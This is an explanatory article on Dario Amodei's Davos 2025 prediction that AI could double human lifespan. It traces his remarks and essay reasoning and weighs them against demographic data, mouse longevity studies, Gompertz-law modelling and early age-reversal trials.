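# Dario Amodei's Davos 2025 prediction that AI could double human lifespan

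## What Amodei said at Davos, and what he has said since

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In January 2025, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, he suggested that AI might fit a century of progress in biology into five to ten years, and that this could double the human lifespan. He also guessed that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The medical forecast depends on that guess, since the five to ten years begin only once such AI exists.

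The prediction assumes that another hundred years of biology without AI would be enough to double lifespan, that AI could do that century's work in a decade or less, and that AI this capable is close. Amodei had set out the reasoning three months before Davos in an essay, "Machines of Loving Grace". He calls such AI "powerful AI", meaning AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

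Amodei made the lifespan remark in a few sentences of one answer on a panel. Much of what people have since associated with it comes from other conversations that week or from headlines.

### Three appearances in one week

On Tuesday 21 January, Amodei spoke to Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* for half an hour at Journal House, the newspaper's venue in Davos. BGR's *Anthropic CEO Says Claude May Match Some Of ChatGPT's Key Features* covers the interview topic by topic. Much of it was about products, including web search, voice and memory for Claude, and it then turned to jobs, regulation, Amazon and Google, and competition with China. Stern and Amodei also discussed when AI would overtake people, and he was vaguer about this than the coverage suggests. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans …"* quotes his answer at length. "I don't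 know if it'll be 2027," he said, adding that it could plausibly take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer". BGR shortened this to AI surpassing human intelligence by 2027. Lifespan is not among BGR's topics, and the published record places that remark on a panel two days later.

Amodei spoke on the World Economic Forum's *Technology in the World* panel on the morning of Thursday 23 January. The other speakers were Mark Rutte, the secretary-general of NATO, and executives from Salesforce, Alphabet, Uber and Pfizer. Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber had just said that the full effect of self-driving vehicles was 15 to 20 years away. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, said that Amodei talks in months where other people talk in years, and asked him how fast the world was about to turn upside down.

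Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025) includes a machine transcript of Amodei's answer. He began by saying that models improve as developers put more computing power into them, and that the previous three to six months had made him more confident. He said models were starting to match PhD students in mathematics, programming and biology. He therefore guessed, though he was "still not certain", that systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would arrive in 2026 or 2027.

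He then said that the physical world, laws and institutions would slow progress, and that drug companies would still have to run clinical trials. But he said AI could move work to an earlier, quicker stage, so that researchers might learn from an early trial what they now learn from a late one, and from cells in a dish what they now learn from an early trial.

Amodei ended by guessing that biology and similar fields could make a century of progress in five to ten years, "if we really get this AI stuff right", though he said this was "not a very exact science". Given what people might achieve in a hundred years of biology without AI, he said, "a doubling of the human lifespan is not at all crazy". If AI could speed up that work, "we may be able to get" there in five to ten years. He called this "the grand vision". Rutte spoke next and turned to bureaucracy and the war in Ukraine.

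Amodei hedged heavily in this short passage. "Guess", "may" and "not a very exact science" all lower the confidence he expressed, and something can be "not at all crazy" and still unlikely. He also made the prediction conditional on getting AI right, which is a broad condition. If people are still dying at the usual ages in 2037, he could reply that the world did not get AI right, without contradicting anything he said on the panel.

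The same week, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, interviewed Amodei at Zurich House in a session sponsored by the insurer Zurich. Zurich's *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025) lists "living to 150" among the subjects, and Amodei seems to have given numbers and a date for the claim there. A set of online notes, *I would bet even odds that by 2037, human lifespan will have …*, paraphrases the exchange. In that version, Amodei calls a doubling of the speed of drug development conservative, a tenfold speed-up realistic, and a hundredfold one possible but less likely. He says a hundred years of biology without AI could raise life expectancy from today's 70 to 80 years to about 140, so if advanced AI exists by, say, 2027, people might live to 140 or 150 by 2037.

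Those sentences are the note-taker's, not Amodei's, though they broadly match what he said on the panel. The phrase "even odds" in the title comes from a social media post linked in the notes, and the paraphrase itself gives no odds of anyone reaching 150. Even odds would be a much stronger claim than the one he made on the panel. If the three premises were independent, it would require roughly 80 per cent confidence in each. Anyone quoting the phrase as his should check the recording first.

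### Which lifespan, and by when

"Human lifespan" can mean two quite different things, and on the panel Amodei did not say which he had in mind.

Life expectancy at birth is the average age at which newborns would die if a given year's death rates held throughout their lives. TechSpot, a technology news site, put the American figure for 2022 at 77.4 years, so doubling it would give almost 155. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that members of a species reach. The verified human record is 122 years, which would double to 244.

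Amodei more likely meant life expectancy. The *Economist* paraphrase gives a starting point of 70 to 80 years and an end point of 140 or 150, far below 244. But even this smaller increase would require maximum lifespan to rise a long way, because with a life expectancy of 155, the average person would outlive the longest-lived human on record by more than thirty years.

The choice of measure also affects what anyone could observe by 2037. No one alive in 2025 had a verified age above 122, so no one can have a verified age above 134 in 2037, whatever medicine achieves. Life expectancy can rise faster than that because statisticians calculate it from a single year's deaths. If death rates at every age fell far enough in 2036, life expectancy for that year would double, even though nobody had yet lived to 150. Talk of people living to 150 by 2037 can therefore only mean that people could by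 then expect to reach that age.

Five years after powerful AI in 2026 would be 2031, and ten years after powerful AI in 2027 would be 2037, the year in the *Economist* paraphrase. Both years are uncertain. On the panel, Amodei also said he was perhaps "two or three years away from the enabling technologies", which could mean early 2028. At Journal House he had acknowledged that 2027 might be too soon. Either delay would push the end of the window past 2037.

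### The first reactions, and the money

The early coverage was mostly derisive. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* called the idea "laughable on just about every level". It took a doubling to mean Americans living to about 160, and countered with an estimate that only 3.1 per cent of women and 1.3 per cent of men born in 2019 will reach 100. TechSpot wrote that life expectancy would not reach almost 155 before the end of 2030, "no matter how advanced your AI". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* was more neutral, but also took him to mean average lifespan.

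Some of the coverage misreported what he said. Gizmodo changed "may" to "will". TechSpot arrived at 2030 by counting five years from the day of the panel, but Amodei's five to ten years begin only once powerful AI exists. Correcting the date probably doesn't help him much, because the sceptics objected mainly to the size of the jump in lifespan, and an extra seven years does little to answer that.

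Gizmodo also quoted the University of Illinois Chicago public health professor S. Jay Olshansky, who wished that people would "stop exaggerating" about lives of 100, 120 or 150 years. He said this in October 2024 about claims for life-extending treatments in general, not in reply to Amodei, but it also applies to Amodei's prediction.

Other accounts combined remarks Amodei made separately that week. *Doubling Lifespans and Superintelligence* (Blum, 2025) put the panel quotation next to a statement that he had told reporters superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), was feasible by 2027. Amodei avoids the term AGI and, according to Windows Central, dismissed it as a "marketing term" in a separate interview with CNBC, but a reader of Blum's account would take the two remarks for a single forecast made in the same terms. The Forum's own write-up (Moskvitch, 2025) reported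 the century of scientific progress in five or ten years but did not mention lifespan, the boldest part of the prediction.

Anthropic was raising money at a $60 billion valuation at the time, and TechSpot assumed that the head of an AI company would talk up AI. Amodei's panel answer gives some support to that suspicion, because he moved straight from "the grand vision" to the first step towards it, a product Anthropic was developing called "virtual collaborator". It would open Google Docs, use Slack and work for hours or days with an occasional check from a manager. But TechSpot also acknowledged that he has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and did postdoctoral research at Stanford, and he had published the medical argument in an essay months before. His commercial motive is a fair reason to discount his confidence, but it doesn't affect how fast biological research can go.

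### From longer lives to cures

Amodei has gone on making large promises about health. The doubled lifespan is harder to find in his own later words.

The prediction's clearest later appearance is in a *60 Minutes* report of November 2025. CBS News wrote that Amodei "has said he thinks" AI could help cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan, which may refer to the interview or to something he had said earlier. In the words CBS quoted directly, he asked whether AI systems working with the best human scientists could bring "10 times the rate of progress", and so fit the medical advances of the whole 21st century into five or ten years. He calls this the compressed 21st century. It is the same argument he made on the panel, but without the claim that lifespan could double.

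In the World Economic Forum's podcast from the January 2026 Davos meeting, Amodei said that AI "will help us cure cancer" and "may" help eradicate tropical diseases, then turned to the "immense and grave risks". His 2026 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat covered similar topics. The summary of it in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO* doesn't mention longer lives. It lists cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and psychological disorders as things AI might cure, and includes his caution that regulation and physical laws limit what intelligence can do.

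In his 2026 writing, Amodei conceded that "AI will cure cancer" has become a cliché that many people think is deceptive. But according to *Anthropic CEO预言：癌症、心脏病等或在10年内成为历史* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he repeated in a personal essay in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases within the next five to ten years.

Two months later, as Anthropic prepared to list on the stock market, Amodei said in the company's video for prospective investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness might be things of the past in less than ten years, provided people apply AI properly. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that his 2024 essay was much more careful. In it, he said that some rare or difficult cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be hard to undo, and he counted the years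 only from the arrival of powerful AI.

Neither outlet reported a lifespan claim in the video. 凤凰网's article does mention a doubled lifespan as something Amodei told *60 Minutes* the year before, but its version of the claim is firmer than what CBS published.

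## The argument in "Machines of Loving Grace"

In his panel answer, Amodei left out nearly all of the reasoning in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay sketches a world where everything goes right with AI, and he warned readers that it would consist of guesses.

The prediction depends heavily on the definition of powerful AI, because its timeline starts when such AI arrives. Amodei describes a system that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners and can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer, such as ordering materials or directing experiments. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on separate problems or collaborate as people do. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

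### What intelligence can and cannot speed up

Amodei rejects two common views of what would happen next. One is that AI would repeatedly build better AI and transform the world within days. The other is that data and social institutions already limit the pace of progress, so extra intelligence would add very little. In a November 2024 interview, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said he had more sympathy for the second view because computers had raised productivity less than people had hoped. He understood the economist Tyler Cowen to expect radical change in 50 or 100 years, and said his own instinct was five or ten.

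Amodei borrows an idea from economics to find a position between the two. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Similarly, he wants people to ask how much faster a task goes if someone applies more or better thinking to it and everything else stays the same. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence.

He lists five things that limit those returns. Experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few measurements to choose between their many ideas. Some systems are so complex that small errors multiply, so even vastly more computing power extends forecasts only slightly. People also impose limits through laws,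 habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, no amount of intelligence can overcome the laws of physics.

Amodei expects all of these limits except physical laws to loosen over time. For example, AI might develop experiments on cells that replace slower ones on animals. But he doesn't think more intelligence always helps. In the 2026 interview with Ross Douthat that Sozai transcribed, he doubted that a godlike AI would do much better at such problems than 100 million geniuses.

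His estimate for biology is already much lower because of these limits. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do the thinking of ten million researchers, but he expects them to make the important discoveries come at least ten times as fast. He has already accounted for the time experiments take, though he may have given it too little weight.

### From one discovery a year to ten

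Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that does the whole job, including designing experiments, running them through lab robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods. This is his reply to the many biologists who doubt that AI will change their field much, because it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described a future in which a professor who once had 50 graduate students has 1,000 AI ones, which read the literature, order equipment, check images for contamination and choose the next experiment. Later the roles would reverse, and the AI would run the lab.

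The rest of the argument is about what such a workforce would discover. Amodei thinks that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, and a new tool helps with many diseases at once. His examples include better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He told Fridman that biologists' biggest problem is that they can't see what is going on inside a body and are even less able to change it.

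Amodei gives several reasons to think that more talent would produce more of these tools. The same few people often make several of the discoveries, which suggests that skill matters. If slow experiments were the main obstacle, the successes would be spread more evenly among researchers. Many successful projects were cheap or began as afterthoughts, so money alone can't explain them. Some discoveries also came years later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, he says, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

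Amodei's CRISPR example is weaker than he makes it sound. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't show that they belong to an immune system until 2007. The key gene-editing paper followed five years later. A cleverer scientist might have shortened both periods, but during the first twenty years biologists lacked some of the necessary knowledge as well as missing a connection.

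Amodei also thinks that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so teams could pursue them in parallel. He guesses that there are hundreds left to make. In a footnote he suggests a few, such as more selective gene editing, tissue regrowth, and ways to activate the immune system against cancer and suppress it in autoimmune disease. As proof that AI can do this kind of work, he points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, though he acknowledges that it is a narrow tool.

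Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and so deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century."

At ten times the normal pace, 50 years of progress would take five years and 100 years of progress would take ten. The Davos version, a century of progress in as little as five years, would require a twentyfold speed-up. Amodei ties the doubled lifespan to the full century of progress, so under his central estimate of a tenfold speed-up, it would come at the late end of the five-to-ten-year window.

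Amodei's tenfold figure applies to the big discoveries, but his argument depends on extending it to biology as a whole. He does this by saying that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from those discoveries. If they instead drove half of all progress and the other half continued at its old pace, biology would advance 5.5 times as fast, and a century of progress would take about 18 years.

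### Why a decade and not a year

Amodei is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to the idea that it could deliver 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. These positions seem inconsistent, since both require a speed-up of at least a hundredfold.

Waiting time explains the difference. If a new treatment needs four rounds of mouse experiments, each lasting six months, and nobody can design a round before seeing the results of the last, the work will take two years. More teams could develop more treatments in that time, but they couldn't finish any one of them sooner. So AI could multiply how much gets done in a decade far more easily than it could shorten the first few steps. Amodei adds in a footnote that AI might choose better experiments and so need fewer rounds, but he thinks some minimum will remain.

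### Clinical trials

Testing drugs on people is the most obvious bottleneck, and Amodei accepts that bureaucracy makes it worse, but he blames much of the delay on the drugs' small benefits. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, and researchers need a huge trial to detect a benefit that small. Statistical theory supports this point, since halving the size of an effect generally quadruples the number of patients a trial needs.

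Very effective drugs get approved faster. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. If AI produces much better drugs, he expects each to take about a year from start to finish. A few attempts at that pace, with many drugs in testing at once, would fit comfortably inside a decade. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI could improve trial design, so that a trial that used to need 5,000 people and a year to enrol them might need 500 people and two months. He didn't expect simulation to replace trials altogether.

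Amodei thinks that once a medicine exists, people generally get to use it. He contrasts this with nuclear power and supersonic flight, where he says regulation or misplaced fears held back technology that worked.

Researchers testing a vaccine can count infections within months, but they might need decades to show that a drug that slows ageing helps anyone live longer. Amodei acknowledges this problem and says that ageing research in particular needs a faster way to learn from each attempt.

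### Why lifespan would double

Amodei begins his predictions for a compressed century with disease. He expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infections, though in a footnote he excludes fast-evolving ones such as drug-resistant hospital bacteria. He also expects it to eliminate most cancer. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. A century at that pace would cut them by about 87 per cent, which is consistent with his prediction but short of the 95 per cent reduction he also considers possible.

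The doubled lifespan comes last, and Amodei offers four supports for it:

- Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years during the 20th century, so another doubling, to 150, would be "on trend".
- Drugs already exist that raise maximum lifespan in rats by 25 to 50 per cent, with limited ill effects.
- Some animals, including certain turtles, live for 200 years, so humans are evidently not at a theoretical upper limit.
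- Reliable biomarkers of ageing, meaning measurements that show how fast someone is ageing without waiting for illness or death, would let researchers run quick trials.

The trend is Amodei's only reason to expect a doubling in particular, while the rats and turtles suggest that it is biologically possible. Biomarkers affect how soon it could happen. They don't yet exist in the form he wants, and he guesses that they are the most important missing piece. He specifies that nobody should be able to game them, because a drug might improve the reading without slowing the ageing behind it.

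Amodei concedes in his footnotes, more openly than in the main text, that slowing ageing differs biologically from curing disease, and that the 20th century's gains came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. He says this is "one place" where he is willing to set the biology aside and trust the statistical trend, because smooth trends always combine very different causes and human science would probably find a way to continue this one. He therefore offers a mechanism for faster discovery but supports the doubling itself mainly by extrapolating from the past trend.

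In another footnote, Amodei concedes that humanity might double its lifespan within the five to ten years without knowing it yet, so not seeing a doubling by 2037 wouldn't prove him wrong.

Amodei also suggests, with less confidence, that once people live to 150, medicine might reach escape velocity, the point at which it adds more than a year of remaining life for each year that passes. Most people alive today could then live as long as they want, although he says there is "no guarantee this is biologically possible".

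### Others who expect something similar

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist who studies ageing and has had access to OpenAI's models as a collaborator, is at least as optimistic. In FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, he predicted that the next ten years would bring as much progress as the last century. He expects escape velocity in eight to ten years and a complete reversal of ageing within 20. He bases this partly on his own lab, where he says AI now does months of data analysis in minutes and picks the two most useful experiments out of a hundred.

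Unutmaz thinks drug trials could take months or weeks instead of years if they used "digital twins", computer models of individual patients detailed enough to predict how each would respond to a drug. FoundMyFitness notes that no validated digital twin of this kind is available to consumers. Unutmaz is also less worried than Amodei about measuring ageing, because he thinks it would soon be clear that a drug worked if it gave an old person the muscles and fitness of a 20-year-old. However, better fitness at 80 doesn't establish that anyone will reach 150.

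The futurist Ray Kurzweil has made such forecasts for much longer. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, Kurzweil (2024) argued that people underestimate medical progress because they expect the next twenty years to resemble the last twenty, when progress is exponential. He expected simulators to produce some safety and efficacy data in hours by the end of the 2020s, and the most diligent people to reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030. In an October 2025 lecture, covered in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he put the date at roughly 2032.

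Both men support Amodei's conclusion more than they support his argument. They rely heavily on simulated patients, whereas he told Fridman that running the experiment will often work better than any model, however smart the modeller. Poor results from simulation would therefore weaken his case less than theirs.

### The three premises

Amodei gives very different amounts of support to the three premises behind the Davos prediction:

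- (A) A century of biology without AI would double the human lifespan.
- (B) Powerful AI can compress that century into a decade or less.
- (C) Powerful AI arrives around 2026 or 2027.

Most of the essay's biology section argues that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. The claim that this much progress could double the human lifespan gets one paragraph and a footnote. Amodei doesn't argue in the essay that powerful AI will arrive soon. He says it could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, and then sets the question aside.

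He discussed C further on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that models had gone from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate and then towards a PhD in about two years, and that extending this trend would give powerful AI in 2026 or 2027. He called this extrapolation "totally unscientific" and thought a mild delay was most likely. In the 2026 interview transcribed by Sozai, he said powerful AI might be one or two years away, or perhaps five.

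All three premises must hold for lifespan to double between 2031 and 2037. If powerful AI arrives five years late, so does the doubling. If AI speeds biology up threefold instead of tenfold, a century of progress takes about 33 years, and many people now in middle age won't live to see the doubling. If A is false, a century of progress won't double lifespan, however quickly it happens. AI would then have to supply more than a century of progress, which Amodei considers possible but doesn't predict.

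## Whether a century of biology would double lifespan

Premise A is that another hundred years of ordinary biology would double the human lifespan. This premise does not involve AI, so demographers and researchers on ageing can test it against what they already know. Amodei gives four supports for it, of which the trend in life expectancy matters most.

### Whether a doubling is "on trend"

Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years in the 20th century, and Amodei treats this as a near-doubling that another century could repeat. But another gain of 35 years would bring life expectancy to 110, not 150. Demographers usually measure the rise in years. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* puts it at about three years per decade in developed countries for most of the century. At that pace, life expectancy would rise by 30 years in a century, less than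 half of the 75 needed to double it.

Counting in years makes sense because, as Amodei concedes, the gain came largely from saving the young. A child who survives an infection at three may live another 80 years, but someone who survives a heart attack at 85 will probably die of something else fairly soon. Few children now die in rich countries, so medicine has to extend the lives of older people, and each success adds fewer years.

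Life expectancy has also been rising more slowly. In October 2024, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published a study of radical life extension in *Nature Aging*. They examined death rates and life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Hong Kong and the United States. Gains slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. According to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of six and a half years since 1990, compared with the almost nine years that a pace of three years per decade would have added.

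*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, by Olshansky's group, also estimates that an average of 5.1 per cent of girls and 1.8 per cent of boys born recently in these populations will reach 100. Hong Kong had the highest figures, at 12.8 and 4.4 per cent. According to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, the researchers put the ceiling at 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men unless medicine can slow ageing considerably. For life expectancy to reach 150, the great majority of people would have to live past 100.

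They also calculated that a life expectancy of 110 would require cures for most of today's major causes of death. Amodei expects roughly that from a century of biology, so 110 may be within reach on his assumptions, but the other 40 years needed to reach 150 would have to come from something other than those cures.

A single year's death rates can mislead, because an epidemic can lower life expectancy for that year while barely changing how long most people eventually live. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) therefore follows people by year of birth. It uses six methods to forecast the remaining mortality of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. For people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each successive birth year. For those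 born later, the forecast gain is 0.22 to 0.29 years, a slowdown of 37 to 52 per cent. If the old pace had continued, people born in 1980 could have expected to reach 100, but the forecasts put life expectancy below 100 for every birth year up to 2000.

Some of these methods had underestimated how long earlier generations would live, but not by enough to explain the whole slowdown. In Switzerland, more than half of the slowdown came from deaths before age five, which have already happened and did not need to be forecast. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the predicted pace of improvement, the Swiss gains were still smaller than the earlier ones.

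Amodei trusts science to find a new way to continue the trend, and this has happened before. In the 1960s, many experts thought progress was nearly over because rich countries had already beaten most infectious disease, but then deaths from heart disease fell sharply. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* cites this as a reason for optimism and notes that parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland are still making gains. But the fall in heart disease only helped life expectancy keep rising by a few years per decade, and the next advance would have to do much more to double lifespan.

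### Whether there is a limit

Average lifespan has risen far more than the greatest age anyone reaches. *Extending maximal human lifespan* reports that median lifespan has risen by 50 years over two centuries, while the limit of about 120 "hasn't budged". The age of the world's oldest living person has risen by about a year per decade since 1960, a rate that would add ten years in a century.

Some researchers reject the idea of a fixed limit. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that anti-ageing treatments lengthen maximum lifespan in animals but that doctors haven't yet used any in people, so the human record shows only how long people live without them. In *Will humans start living to 150 soon?*, the anthropologist John Hawks compares maximum age to the height of the tallest redwood, because the number of outliers depends on how many trees there are and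 where they grow.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Olshansky calls his limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks that slowing ageing could break it, according to the University of Illinois Chicago. Aubrey de Grey, a longtime advocate of defeating ageing, accepts the study's data but objects to the word "implausible" in its title. In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* he says the paper establishes that large gains need breakthroughs against ageing, but gives no reason to think they won't come. He has a point, since no one can work out from death rates between 1990 and 2019 how well a future drug will work, though those rates do show that treating one disease after another is unlikely to get people to 150. Premise A therefore depends on whether biologists can learn to slow ageing itself.

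### Drugs in rats and mice

As evidence, Amodei says that existing drugs raise maximum lifespan in rats by 25 to 50 per cent. He links to a study of mice, *Inhibition of IL-11 signalling extends mammalian healthspan and lifespan* (2024). Widjaja, Lim and colleagues injected the mice with an antibody that blocks interleukin-11, a protein that promotes inflammation, starting at an age they equate to about 55 in people. Median lifespan, the age by which half the animals had died, rose by 22.5 per cent in males and 25 per cent in females. These figures are for median lifespan in mice, not maximum lifespan in rats, and only the female figure reaches the bottom of his range.

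A later experiment fits his claim better. Gkioni, Nespital and colleagues (2025), in *The geroprotectors trametinib and rapamycin combine additively to extend mouse healthspan*, fed mice both rapamycin (a transplant drug) and trametinib (a melanoma drug). The combination raised median lifespan by 34.9 per cent in females and 27.4 per cent in males, and maximum lifespan by 32.4 and 26.1 per cent. These mice also had high blood sugar, and the females gained fat and lost lean mass.

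The Interventions Testing Program, funded by the US National Institute on Aging, runs stricter tests. It uses genetically varied mice, repeats each experiment at three sites and publishes its failures. In *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) count 14 drugs or combinations that have lengthened the lives of mice in the programme, nine of them only in males. Rapamycin alone raised median lifespan by 23 per cent in males and 26 per cent in females. The largest increase was 29 per cent, in males given rapamycin with the diabetes drug acarbose. Most of the largest effects on record come from outside the programme and have not yet been independently confirmed, according to *Sex-specific insights into drug-induced lifespan extension and weight loss in mice*.

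If people gained the full 34.9 per cent, an American life expectancy of 77.4 years would rise to about 104. Adding more drugs might raise that, but not reliably, since Austad and colleagues report that rapamycin with metformin, another diabetes drug, did not significantly outperform rapamycin alone. In Amodei's favour, nobody designed rapamycin or trametinib to slow ageing, and a century is a long time to look for something better.

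Nobody knows how much would carry over to people. About 80 per cent of the programme's mice die of cancer, so a drug that only prevents tumours can look like one that slows ageing. Rapamycin seems to do more than prevent tumours, because treated mice also had fewer age-related changes in the heart, liver and tendons. But mice don't have heart attacks or get Alzheimer's, as Friend points out in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025), and more than 80 per cent of treatments tested in animals fail in people. Even severe calorie restriction, which has lengthened rodents' lives in experiments since 1935, gave conflicting results in two long studies of monkeys.

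Researchers have been too hopeful about doubling lifespan before. In the 1990s, after a change to a single gene doubled a worm's lifespan, the ageing researchers Simon Melov and Gordon Lithgow wrote on a bar napkin what they expected for mammals. Lithgow predicted that lifespans would double within five years, and Melov predicted that they would more than double. Melov later told Friend that the "five- to ten-year horizon for huge breakthroughs has never gotten any closer."

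### What long-lived animals show

The turtles Amodei cites show that an animal with a backbone can live for 200 years. The bowhead whale is a better example because it is a mammal, and Hawks gives its lifespan as more than 200 years. In most mammals the risk of death climbs steeply with age, but in naked mole-rats it doesn't seem to rise at all, according to Works in Progress' *The perks of being a mole rat*.

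Bowhead whales show that no law of nature caps mammals' lifespans at 122 years. But a bowhead has its genes from conception, and those genes evolved together over millions of years. Its long life is not evidence that a drug could make an adult human, whose body is already formed, age like a whale. Biologists might find useful mechanisms in such animals, and a century would give them time to look, but the animals' existence is little evidence of how long the search would take.

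### Measuring whether a treatment works

Researchers largely agree with Amodei that the field needs a reliable biomarker of ageing. Austad and colleagues write that the lack of any immediate measure of the rate of ageing is holding back drug development. They have proposed 12 candidate "aging rate indicators", changes that seem to appear in mice whether a diet, a drug or a mutation slowed their ageing. They still have to test how robust the indicators are, find versions that work in blood, and then try them in dogs, monkeys and people.

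No current biomarker can predict how many years a treatment will add to a patient's life, though some may predict quite well who will die sooner. Amodei worries about drugs that improve only the biomarker, but a biomarker can also make a good drug look bad. Rapamycin raised blood sugar in the mice whose lives it lengthened, so a researcher judging it by blood sugar alone would have rejected it. Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, lengthened the lives of male mice and shortened those of females when treatment began at 16 months of age, so a good biomarker would have to indicate benefit in males and harm in females.

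Human measurements are just as puzzling. Friend reports that people with four organs that are "youthful" for their age are much less likely to get kidney disease or arthritis, but those with seven such organs have a much higher risk of diabetes and Parkinson's.

To confirm that a biomarker predicts longer life under treatment, researchers also need a treatment that has already lengthened people's lives, but they need the biomarker to find such a treatment quickly. They could avoid this problem by studying mice, which live only about two years, but the value of the results would depend on how well they predict what happens in people.

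### How much ageing would have to slow

A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not a forecast, shows how different curing disease is from slowing ageing. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, a pattern known as the Gompertz law. In this illustration, the yearly risk of death at age *x* is a·e^(bx), where *a* sets the general level of risk and *b* sets how fast it climbs with age. The value of *b* is 0.09, which gives a doubling time of 7.7 years, and *a* is set so that the most common age at death is 85.

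In this model, the most common age at death is ln(b/a)/b, the age at which the yearly risk equals *b*. Slowing ageing lowers *b*. Cutting the risk by the same proportion at all ages lowers *a*, and each extra year of life then requires a further cut of about 9 per cent.

| Change | Commonest age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| Risk halved at every age | 93 |
| Risk cut by 95 per cent at every age | 118 |
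| Risk cut about 545-fold at every age | 155 |
| *b* halved from birth | 155 |
| *b* halved from age 50 | 105 |
| *b* halved from age 65 | 90 |

If medicine cut deaths from every cause, including accidents, by the 95 per cent that Amodei considers possible for cancer, the most common age at death would be only 118. Adding 70 years this way would mean preventing 544 of every 545 deaths at each age. Halving the rate of ageing from birth would also add 70 years, which is why many researchers would rather work on ageing than on single diseases.

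That would help people born after the treatment arrived, but not those already middle-aged. Someone who starts treatment at 50 has already accumulated a good deal of risk, which slower ageing wouldn't remove. Even if ageing stopped at 80, the risk of death would stay at nearly 6 per cent a year, which would give about 17 more years of life on average. To reach 150, a 50-year-old would need medicine that almost stops ageing or reverses it, and an 80-year-old would need medicine that reverses it.

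The mouse experiments suggest that the model may underestimate the benefit of starting treatment late. Austad and colleagues report that rapamycin gave essentially its full benefit when mice first received it in midlife. The drug may therefore reverse some of the accumulated risk as well as slow its growth. Nobody has shown that it does this in people.

### Attempts to reverse ageing

Partial cellular reprogramming is one attempt to reverse ageing. Shinya Yamanaka, then at Kyoto University, found that four proteins could turn a mature cell back into something like a stem cell. The full process is dangerous in a living animal because cells may die or grow into cancers. Researchers therefore try to stop it partway, so that a nerve cell, for example, becomes younger but remains a nerve cell. Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, now at the biotechnology company Altos Labs, used a controlled dose on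 mice with a premature-ageing disease, and they lived 30 per cent longer than untreated ones. The result is encouraging, but mice with this disease are unusually short-lived.

The first human trial began in April 2026. Max reports in *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) that a doctor in California injected a treatment called ER-100 into one eye of a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. ER-100 causes cells to make three of Yamanaka's four proteins. It omits the fourth, which David Sinclair, a Harvard geneticist who helped invent the treatment, blames for the cancer risk. The trial will eventually include 12 patients and may last up to five years. This phase tests only whether the treatment is safe. Another company, NewLimit, plans to start testing a treatment for liver cells in people in 2027.

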